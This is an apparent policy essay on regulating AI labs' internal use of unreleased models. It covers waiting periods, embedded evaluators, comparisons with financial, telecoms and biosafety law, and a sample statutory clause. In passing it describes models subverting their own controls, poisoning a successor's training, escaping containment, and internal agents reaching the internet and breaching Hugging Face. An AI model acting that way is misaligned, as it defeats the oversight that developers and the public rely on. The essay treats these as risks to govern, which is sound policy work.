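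In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Labs would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, would check the lab's safety practices. A "speed limit" would restrict the use of new models in AI research. The fifth principle is to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei would also let the government block a model's training or internal use, as well as its release, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

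Under the state laws, the example lab's agents could work for 86 days before either state learned of the model. A risk assessment at the start of internal use would fill this gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes with approval that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

The speed limit is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a lab could not use it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. The lab could still sell the model, test it, study its safety or use it to draft contracts, and could continue AI research with its older models. Checking compliance would require someone who can see what the lab's agents are working on. In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment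 to slow down.

California's proposed cap covers models that design their successors "without human input", so whether it applies could depend on how many engineers approve the agents' work. A waiting period avoids this problem because the new model can't legally do that work at all. A drafter would still have to decide what counts as improving a future model. Amodei points out that labs have for years used AI for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. That code helps to train the next model, so a strict definition would cover it, but this would hinder a lab fairly little because an older model could write the code.

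Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for capabilities research. The wording doesn't clearly cover a checkpoint that staff use before training ends, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Opus 4.6.

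Critics consider both periods too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because the lab continues its research with its best deployed model, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back.

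Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. They fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI automates AI research. Even then, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

Lifland's estimate also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, but Amodei's rule covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A lab could improve its model in many small steps, argue that none was significant, and so avoid the wait.

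A short wait may still be useful. Lifland values Anthropic's trial partly as practice for longer waits. A two-month wait would also give testers a chance to examine a model before it could tamper with its successor's training.

### Release before research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, accepts the waiting period but would start it later. A lab could use a model to build its successor only after the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. The lab could take as long as it needed to test the model and add safeguards before release. It could also block the public version from doing advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to speed up their own work during the wait.

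Anyone can see when a model becomes available, so no inspector is needed to establish when the 90 days begin, but someone would still have to check what the lab did with the model before they ended. About a week earlier, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* had proposed a simpler rule that labs could use only publicly released models for internal research.

Without the rule, Patel expects labs to stop releasing anything close to their best models. Preparing a release takes work on safeguards, interfaces and legal questions, which slows research on the next model, and each release might provoke the public or the government. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's release without also delaying development and internal use. Its examples include the export controls on Claude Fable. Under Patel's rule, a government that delayed a release would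 automatically delay the research too.

The rule might also lead labs to publish dangerous models. Many lab employees already think their strongest models are unsafe to release. Patel replies that if a lab can't trust a model with the public, the model is even less fit to build its successor. If the lab's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a bioweapon, the lab can't rely on them to catch agents poisoning the training data for the next model. In his view, the problems a lab must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before automating its research.

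This is convincing for a model that deceives its developers, but less so for a well-behaved model that a determined stranger could trick into helping with a weapon. The lab's own engineers are unlikely to try that, so using the model internally might be safe even if releasing it wasn't. Patel's rule wouldn't force the lab to release the model, but the lab couldn't use it for AI research in the meantime. A lab in a hurry would therefore have a reason to cut short its work on safeguards and release the model early, so that the waiting period could begin. Having a regulator approve the safeguards before release would reduce that danger.

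The lab might also release a heavily restricted version and use an unrestricted one for research. Patel seems to allow for this, since one of his examples is that Anthropic couldn't use Mythos for internal AI research unless Fable was also public. Ninety days of public use might reveal little about how the version without safeguards behaves.

### Filing a fingerprint with an auditor

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes starting the waiting period when the lab files a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights, with an outside auditor. Even a slight change to the weights would change the hash, so the lab couldn't substitute another model later. The auditor wouldn't need a copy of the weights to hold the lab to its filing.

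For a set number of days after the filing, the lab could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days. It might rise to 90 because more capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only in swarms of agents or during very long tasks.

This forbids more than Amodei's rule, since the lab's lawyers couldn't use the checkpoint either. The lab could still continue training the same weights. Wang considered blocking that too, but expected labs to respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing. Better methods would also accumulate during the delay, and the next model could then improve very suddenly. In an emergency, the auditor could let the lab use one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. A public body would then confirm or revoke that decision.

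Wang's version handles small improvements better. It covers a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint in the family is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period, so minor improvements add up until they trigger the rule. A lab that claimed a family wasn't covered and later found that it was would owe a penalty. A minimum level of capability would exclude harmless models.

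A lab could still file a new checkpoint every day. After the first wait ended, one would become available each day, so the rule would impose a constant delay of 10 or 90 days. That delay might slow the lab's research, but a 90-day wait could put 90 checkpoints under test at once. Testers would have to choose a few and hope that the others behaved similarly.

The ban on other internal use could also harm safety work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. Under Wang's rule, OpenAI could have found these failures during the waiting period only if a small trial of ordinary work counted as safety testing. Wang's rule would also prevent safety researchers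 from using the new model as an assistant during that period, which Amodei's rule would allow.

### The nine-month lag and the China objection

The AI Futures Project had proposed a much longer wait in *How to pace the US frontier*, published the week after the lab employees' July statement on pacing AI development. Labs would have to wait at least nine months after a model finished training before using it to conduct or assist AI research. They could sell it or use it for other work in the meantime. The group expects that labs would then usually release a model before using it for research, as Patel wants, even without a law requiring them to do so.

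Auditors would look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Ideally the rule would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but the group would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to evade. Most research probably improves both safety and capability. To address this, the group suggests allowing AI safety research only on a reserved share of a lab's computing power and making the lab publish the results. The lab would then have little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety work, because its competitors would benefit from the published results too.

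The nine-month waiting period might also restart whenever a lab retrained an old model to fix a fault. A drafter would need to exempt repairs without letting labs use the exemption for upgrades.

The main objection to a lag this long is competition from China. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead in capabilities at four to eight months, so Chinese labs could do research with better models than American labs could legally use. The group replies that much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms, so a slower American frontier would slow China as well. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. The US government could drop the rule if China got close. American labs are also poorly protected against foreign governments' spies, so developing models faster might give China more to steal.

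These are rough estimates by people who favour a slowdown, and the plan depends on officials noticing in time that the lead has gone. The objection is weaker against a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is shorter than the estimated lead. Amodei opposes a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but, as Mowshowitz explains, he thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

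Lifland finds this too optimistic. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland rates a cap on the share of computing power that a lab spends on capabilities research as about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, including experiments that people run with older models, which a waiting period doesn't affect. A waiting period has more effect in the long term. Setting politics aside, he would combine the two.

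### One training run

Suppose the example lab files the hash of a promising checkpoint on 1 March 2027. It finishes training on 1 April and files the hash of the final weights the same day. It then changes its plans and releases the model on 1 June.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First day the model may help build the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial, 14 days | End of training, 1 April | 15 April 2027 |
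| Amodei's proposed law, 60 to 90 days | End of training, 1 April | Between 31 May and 30 June 2027 |
| Wang's rule for the March checkpoint, 10 to 90 days | Filing, 1 March | Between 11 March and 30 May 2027 |
| Wang's rule for the final weights, 10 to 90 days | Filing, 1 April | Between 11 April and 30 June 2027 |
| Patel's amendment, 90 days | Public release, 1 June | 30 August 2027 |
| AI Futures Project's lag, nine months | End of training, 1 April | 1 January 2028 |

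In the earlier example, with no waiting period, the lab's agents started work on 5 April and its researchers had switched to the successor by 15 June. Under Amodei's law, the agents would by then have had either about two weeks to work on the successor or no time. If the lab kept to its original plan and never released the model, Patel's amendment would stop it from ever using the agents for this work.

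Because these rules depend on a model's capability or age, they could also cover the successor, which falls below the state laws' compute threshold.

The starting point also affects how a lab behaves. If the waiting period starts at the end of training, the lab gains by announcing the end early and calling any further training an update. Starting it when the lab files a hash encourages early filing, which gives testers the checkpoint sooner. With a 10-day wait, the lab could use the March checkpoint three weeks before training ended, but only the exact version it had filed.

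### What embedded evaluators do

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also try to corrupt its successor long before the lab releases either one. Other risks depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use.

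Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators would verify that a lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Unlike bank supervisors, who work for the government and have legal powers, embedded evaluators are there because a lab agreed to let them in.

A few years ago, evaluators rarely had even limited access. For a review of Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR received some unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In October 2026, METR reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents after researchers with deep access had tested it.

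*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR also placed six evaluators at Anthropic that month, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some information must stay confidential because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The evaluators can study this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. The public would still have to trust METR's judgement, but would no longer depend only on Anthropic's.

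### OpenAI's pilot

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

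Each organisation has a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, including during internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will analyse how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than independent evaluation.

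Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

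These terms would limit how well evaluators could enforce a waiting period. Suppose an engineer at the example lab told an evaluator that a team was secretly using the new model to design its successor. Without access to the agents' logs, the evaluator might be able to publish only that the lab had declined to confirm an employee's claim. To avoid depending on anyone's account, evaluators would need continuous access to the logs and a list of every checkpoint in use.

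GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments covering at least the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security controls, and model alignment. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. OpenAI's pilot covers parts of this for a limited time.

### Who pays the evaluators

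AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control. It says AI companies shouldn't own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them. No payment should depend on what evaluators find, though the letter doesn't rule out an ordinary fee from the lab. It also asks labs to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

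Anthropic pays such a fee to the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. An evaluator that relies on one lab for a large contract may hesitate to criticise it, even if the fee doesn't formally depend on the findings. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess.

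Even a well-funded, independent evaluator may have little influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if labs don't give the findings much weight in their decisions. An evaluator who caught the example lab using its model on day 20 of a 60-day wait could publish a report, but only a regulator with legal powers could make the lab stop.

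## The cases compared, and how a law could be drafted to cover internal use

The table compares the laws, rules and bills discussed so far. The example lab sells nothing, and its staff and agents use an unreleased model to build a successor. For the older regimes, the last column shows what would result if an AI law copied each rule.

| Regime | Trigger | In-house use | Conditions | Main reason | Example lab |
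|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US family office rule | Paid investment advice to others | Exempt | Family clients, ownership and control; no offer to the public | The family can protect itself | Exempt without notice |
| EU intragroup swaps | Trading derivatives | Exempt from clearing and margin | Central risk controls; notice or approval | Gains and losses cancel within the group | Exempt from some duties after 30 days' notice |
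| EU payment exclusions | Providing payment services | Exempt | Limited networks give notice above €1 million a year | Narrow use, or money that stays in the group | Exempt, with no payments to count |
| Automated trading rules, EU and US | Sending orders to a trading venue | Covered | Limits on orders; in the EU also tests and a kill function | Bad orders can disrupt the market | Covered where agents reach outside systems |
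| US bank model guidance of 2011 | A bank's use of a model | Covered | Independent validation and an inventory | An error could ruin the bank | Covered, mainly for risks to the lab |
| EU telecoms customer rules | Public networks and services | Exempt | Network not mainly for public services | No subscribers to protect | Exempt |
| US wiretap law (CALEA) | Being a telecommunications carrier | Exempt | Duties begin at the link to the internet | Police need to intercept carriers' traffic | Exempt if sealed off |
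| Radio licensing | Transmitting | Covered | A licence, or technical limits for weak devices | Signals interfere with other users | Covered before first use |
| EU digital identity law (eIDAS) | Providing trust services | Exempt | Use only within a closed system | No effect on third parties | Probably exempt until an agent gets out |
| Browser makers' certificate rules | A certificate that browsers would trust | Covered | Technical limits, or disclosure and an audit | Outsiders' computers would accept it | Covered |
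| GDPR | Processing personal data | Covered | Legal basis, records, impact assessment | Protects the people the data describe | Covered only for personal data |
| EU data intermediary rules | Connecting data holders with data users | Exempt | One data holder or a closed group | No separate parties to treat fairly | Probably exempt |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Supplying reports to third parties | Exempt | The firm keeps its own score to itself | Others rely on reports that may be false | Exempt |
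| California automated-decision rules | Significant decisions about people | Covered | Notice, explanation, risk assessment | Protects consumers, including staff | Covered for hiring, not for research |
| EU AI Act, duties on models | Placing a model on the market | Disputed | Recital 97 on integration and internal processes | Some internal processes affect nobody else | Disputed if staff in Dublin use the model |
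| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Covered | Framework and quarterly summaries | Catastrophic risk from internal use | Incident reports only |
| Risk Evaluation Act (US bill) | Developing a system above 10^26 operations for commerce | Partly covered | Must join the tests; the ban applies only to release | Scheming and loss of control | A fine for refusing, but use can continue |
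| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Developing frontier models; most duties also need revenue and high spending | Covered | Summaries, audits, emergency orders | Imminent or catastrophic risk | Incident reports and emergency orders only |
| US executive order of June 2026 | A planned release | Not mentioned | Voluntary access for the government | Cyber risk | No duties |
| US export order of June 2026 (withdrawn) | Access by a foreign person | Covered | A licence | A reported way around safeguards | Covered for foreign staff only |
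| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI services for the public | Exempt | No such service in mainland China | Controls what the public sees | Exempt |

### Does harm to outsiders explain the results?

The simplest explanation would be that lawmakers exempt in-house use when any harm stays within the firm and cover it when harm can reach other people. Many of the rows fit this explanation. A swap between two subsidiaries only moves a loss around the group, and an office phone has no subscriber who could be overcharged. A share order or a radio signal can affect strangers immediately, and regulators cover both even if the firm has no customers.

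Other rows don't fit the pattern. Family offices are exempt, yet one of them, Archegos, cost its banks more than $10 billion. A bank's private credit score is exempt from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, though it can lead the bank to deny someone a loan. An unreleased model in Shanghai could break into someone's servers just as OpenAI's did. The bank guidance is an exception in the other direction, because it covers models whose errors mainly hurt the bank itself. CALEA isn't about harm from the network.

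A better, narrower explanation is that a law tends to exempt in-house use that can't cause the particular harm its drafters had in mind. The Advisers Act protects clients, and Bill Hwang was managing his own money. China's Measures control what the public sees, which doesn't include an internal model's output. If this is right, an exemption is weak evidence that an activity is safe for everyone else. But the explanation is a little too convenient, since one can often describe a law's purpose to fit the result.

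Of the cases compared, the AI laws fit either explanation least well. Kwon and Casper point out that SB 53 and the Risk Evaluation Act both list loss of control as a danger, and that this danger is greatest for internal systems with wide permissions and reduced safeguards. Yet the Risk Evaluation Act prohibits only non-compliant release, and most of SB 53's duties depend on the developer's revenue, although neither release nor revenue has much to do with whether agents escape.

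Several of the older exemptions also made more sense when legislators wrote them. Payment networks later grew, universities joined the internet, and a family office borrowed on the scale of a large hedge fund. Unless exempt organizations have to report such changes, a regulator may learn of them only after losses occur.

### What the older rules can settle

None of the older exemptions applies to an AI lab's use of its model under an AI statute. The family office rule exempts an office only from the Advisers Act, which is why Hwang could still go to prison for fraud. A court interpreting an unclear term in an AI law might look at how other laws use it, as Pistillo does with the EU's rules on chemicals and deforestation, but the AI law's own text and purpose would count for more. The older rules are mainly useful as a source of wording that a legislature could copy and of arguments about whether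 to copy it.

A law based on the family office rule, the telecoms customer rules, the Fair Credit Reporting Act or China's exclusion would exempt the example lab, and one based on the eIDAS wording probably would too. A law based on the trading rules, radio licensing or the browser makers' rules would cover at least the work that can reach outside systems. One based on the EU's swap rules would exempt the lab from some duties, but the regulator would know about the model before anyone used it.

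A lab would therefore be only partly right to argue that the law normally leaves in-house tools alone. But supporters of regulation who borrow from the trading or radio rules would have to find something about AI that officials can check as easily as an order's size or a transmitter's power.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper call the first gap scope ambiguity, where a law leaves unclear whether its duties apply to internal use. Better drafting can only partly fix this, because the same work can be both operational use and research. A broad definition of deployment burdens ordinary experiments, but if the law exempts research broadly to avoid this, a lab can escape the duties by calling almost anything research.

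Another gap arises because laws usually require a company to test a product at a fixed point, while internal systems keep changing. Customers want stable versions, so a company has to release its products in distinct steps, but it has no such reason to keep an internal model unchanged. Staff can also turn one tested model into several variants that then develop separately. An agent may be able to call on other AI systems, rewrite the code they depend on and launch training runs, so testing the agent alone would not show what the systems can do together.

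The last gap is a lack of information, because internal use produces none of the complaints, news coverage and independent tests that follow an outside release. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with drug companies, which must submit their trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

### Ways to draft the duty

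Kwon and Casper suggest basing coverage on what a system does, whatever the company calls it. A duty could begin when the company relies on a model for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. The example lab couldn't avoid the duty by describing its agents' work as research. But a regulator can't easily see how much staff rely on a model, so the lab itself would largely decide whether the duty applied.

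They also suggest requiring a new assessment when tests reveal certain capabilities, such as sophisticated deception. This would help with the problem of static assessment, but a company could train a model to pass the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous traits gives a lab a reason not to look for them.

A limit on internal inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model, would be easier to check. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads or writes. Suppose the example lab's model uses a trillion weights for each token, and each agent processes 100 tokens a second. Ten thousand agents would then perform 2 × 10^18 operations a second and reach a limit of 10^24 operations in just under six days. A single agent would take about 160 years.

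The same numbers show the limit's flaws. One agent with permission to launch training runs might be more dangerous than thousands that sort documents. As models became more efficient, they would also do more work before reaching the limit, so someone would have to keep lowering it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place the duties on the company as a whole. Their test is $1 billion in spending, counting planned as well as past spending. A company that met it might have to report regularly on major new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and report major risky decisions in between. It wouldn't matter whether the lab called the successor a new model or an update, or how much compute its training took.

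A company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be obvious in such a small industry, and other areas of law already have tests for companies under common control. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities might spread to companies well below the threshold. In that case, rules for the largest labs would still be necessary but no longer enough.

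Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* combines a compute threshold with a financial one. Its rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A lab with no sales could therefore be covered because of its research spending. The example lab's successor model, at 8 × 10^25 operations, would be above the compute threshold. But the government's main power would be to block or deter deployment, so whether it could stop internal use would depend on how the law defined "deployment". Amodei's November principles avoid this problem by naming internal use.

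Finally, a law can exempt internal use if the company gives notice and keeps to certain limits. The EU has regulated work inside biology laboratories in roughly this way since 1990.

### The EU's law on contained use

Stix and colleagues looked at how other safety-critical industries handle research and internal use. They focused on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, because harm from these can also spread quickly and be hard to reverse. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009), which replaced a 1990 law, covers one such activity, the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms. A company might, for example, alter bacteria to produce a medicine.

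The directive applies to modifying, growing or storing the organisms under containment, whether or not anyone intends to sell them. According to its recitals, escaped organisms could reproduce and cross borders, and each use is assessed individually because the nature and scale of the risks are not fully known.

The user assesses the risk and assigns the work to one of four classes. If the class is in doubt, the stricter measures normally apply.

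| Class | Risk | Before the work starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notify the authority before first using the premises; after that, keep records |
| 2 | Low | Notify the authority; wait up to 45 days if the premises are new to this level of risk |
| 3 and 4 | Moderate and high | Get the authority's consent, which can take 45 or 90 days |

The user must also tell the authority about any change that could significantly affect the risk, and the authority can then suspend the work. National authorities must organise inspections. An "accident" includes a significant unintended release that *could* endanger health or the environment. A user must therefore report such a release even if it harms nobody, whereas SB 53 does not require this for a loss of control.

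If a modified organism is later authorised for sale, the conditions of that authorisation largely replace the directive, so the organism is supervised from the laboratory onwards.

The law seems to work fairly well. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the experience of Member States* (2026) covers 2022 to 2024 and records no accidents. Inspectors mostly found minor faults, such as outdated paperwork, though some users had started work without notifying anyone. The absence of recorded accidents is only partly reassuring, because authorities usually rely on a laboratory's own safety officer to judge whether a release was significant. Nine countries also reported problems such as delays caused by staff shortages.

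Copying the directive for AI would be harder. Its containment levels specify airlocks, air filters and protective clothing, which an inspector can see. AI has no agreed equivalent, and an AI system, unlike bacteria, might search for ways around its containment. Ninety days is also longer than METR's estimate of how far internal models are ahead of public ones on average. But the basic arrangement could carry over, with records for minor uses, advance notice for riskier ones, and inspections for all of them.

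### A sample clause

The following clause combines these approaches. A "covered developer" is a company that meets Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, counting its affiliates. Internal use includes use by contractors and AI agents. The numbers are illustrative.

> 1. A covered developer must keep a register of the AI models it uses internally and their permissions, and show it to the regulator on request.
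> 2. The developer must notify the regulator at least 30 days before it first allows a model to (a) send requests to computer systems that the developer does not control, (b) change software that monitors or restricts an AI model, or (c) work on the design or training of another general-purpose model, if all such work will total more than 10^24 operations in a month.
> 3. The notice must include the model's test results and permissions. The regulator may inspect the developer, and may limit or prohibit the use if the developer has not shown that it can contain the model and stop it promptly.
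> 4. The developer must give a new notice before it replaces the model with one substantially more capable than the last model it notified.
> 5. Paragraphs 2 and 4 do not apply to safety testing. Safety testing is work whose only purpose is to find, understand or reduce dangers from AI models, on computers that an independent tester has found to be sealed from outside systems.
> 6. The developer must report any unauthorised access by a model to an outside system within 72 hours of learning of it, including access during safety testing.

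Paragraph 4 borrows from Wang's waiting-period proposal so that small improvements add up. A team at OpenAI noticed around 26 May that agents had reached the internet, so paragraph 6 would have required the company to report about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

### Three uses under the clause

In the first case, an engineer uses the unreleased model as a coding assistant, reads the code it writes and adds it to the lab's software. The lab would list the model in its register but wouldn't normally have to give notice, even if some of the code helps to train the successor. If 200 engineers each used five million tokens every working day, the model would perform about 4 × 10^22 operations a month, or 4% of the limit.

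The lab would have to give notice if the assistant could look things up on the web, even just to read manuals, because OpenAI's agents got out through a service for fetching software packages. The lab could instead keep copies of the manuals on its own computers. A regulator could also publish a list of older models that don't need notice. The contained-use directive provides for a similar list of organisms that meet its safety criteria, although the list was still blank when legislators adopted the directive in 2009.

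Suppose researchers run an interpretability experiment in which they switch off parts of the unreleased model's internal activity to see whether it becomes more willing to deceive. Paragraph 2 usually wouldn't apply, because the researchers are studying the model rather than letting it work on another one. If they had thousands of agents train faulty variants for them to examine, they would need the exception for safety testing. They could then start without waiting 30 days if they used a sealed cluster.

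The word "only" in paragraph 5 could cause trouble if the experiment reveals a cheaper way to train models, which the lab would want to use in the successor. Banning this would discourage good research, but allowing it would tempt the lab to describe ordinary research as safety testing. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls conduct on the line between legal avoidance and evasion "avoision", and discusses how firms might use the EU AI Act's exemptions in this way. Requiring the lab to publish what it learned under the exception, as the AI Futures Project suggests for safety research, would reduce that temptation.

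The clause mainly targets the third use, a team of agents training a successor. With 10,000 agents, the lab would pass the monthly limit within a week. In the earlier timetable, it would have had to notify the regulator by 6 March, before starting on 5 April, rather than waiting for the quarterly summaries on 30 June. It would have to notify the regulator even if an engineer approved each design.

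The lab would also need to give a new notice by 16 May to switch to a substantially more capable successor on 15 June. The notice must include test results, so in practice the lab would have to hold the successor back for about a month. But a team of 100 agents would use only about 5% of the compute limit. If they had no access to outside systems or monitoring software, they could work on the successor without notice and might still make an important discovery.

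### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Few companies would bear the cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. The 30-day delay would probably cost them more than the paperwork would.

The directive's compromise on secrecy is sensible. A laboratory can ask the authority to keep information confidential if it gives reasons, but it can't hide its name, the location, the class of work or the expected harmful effects. Under a similar AI law, the regulator could disclose that a lab's agents were training a successor but keep the method secret. The regulator's files would still attract foreign spies, because they would describe the best unreleased models of every large lab. Belgium has changed what it publishes about contained-use permits to prevent misuse of the information.

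The shortage of expertise is harder to solve. If European authorities struggle to keep biosafety specialists after more than three decades, a new AI regulator will struggle to hire people the labs also want. Licensed outside evaluators could do much of the testing, but the regulator would still need staff who could understand their reports and decide within 30 days whether to object.

The penalties Kwon and Casper list are fines based on revenue, a ban on releases until the company complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. The first two would barely affect the example lab, which sells nothing, so personal liability or a fine based on research spending would suit it better.

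### The case for leaving internal use alone

Any such clause is open to reasonable objections. The Hugging Face breach did limited damage and injured nobody, and the victim could already sue. Strict rules on internal use might lead a lab to move the work abroad, as the example lab could do by closing its Dublin office. They might also give a lab less reason to keep a dangerous model in-house, if releasing it brought similar duties. Legislators could easily choose the wrong measure, as they may have done with training compute.

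These arguments are stronger against a power to prohibit internal use than against a register or a duty to report. To sue, a victim must first find out who caused the harm, and a duty to report could make that easier. Someone who thinks the risk is small also has little reason to object to collecting evidence about it, if the cost is modest and the secrets stay safe.

Several recent proposals focus on information about how companies use AI internally. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents and greater visibility into internal deployments. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026)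 goes somewhat further and argues that safeguards should cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

The regulator's power to prohibit a use is the most speculative part of the sample clause, because there is no accepted test of whether a lab can contain its own model. A cautious legislature could therefore leave that power out and enact the register, the notices and the incident reports. However, a regulator that received an alarming notice would then have 30 days to persuade the lab to wait, but could not require it to.
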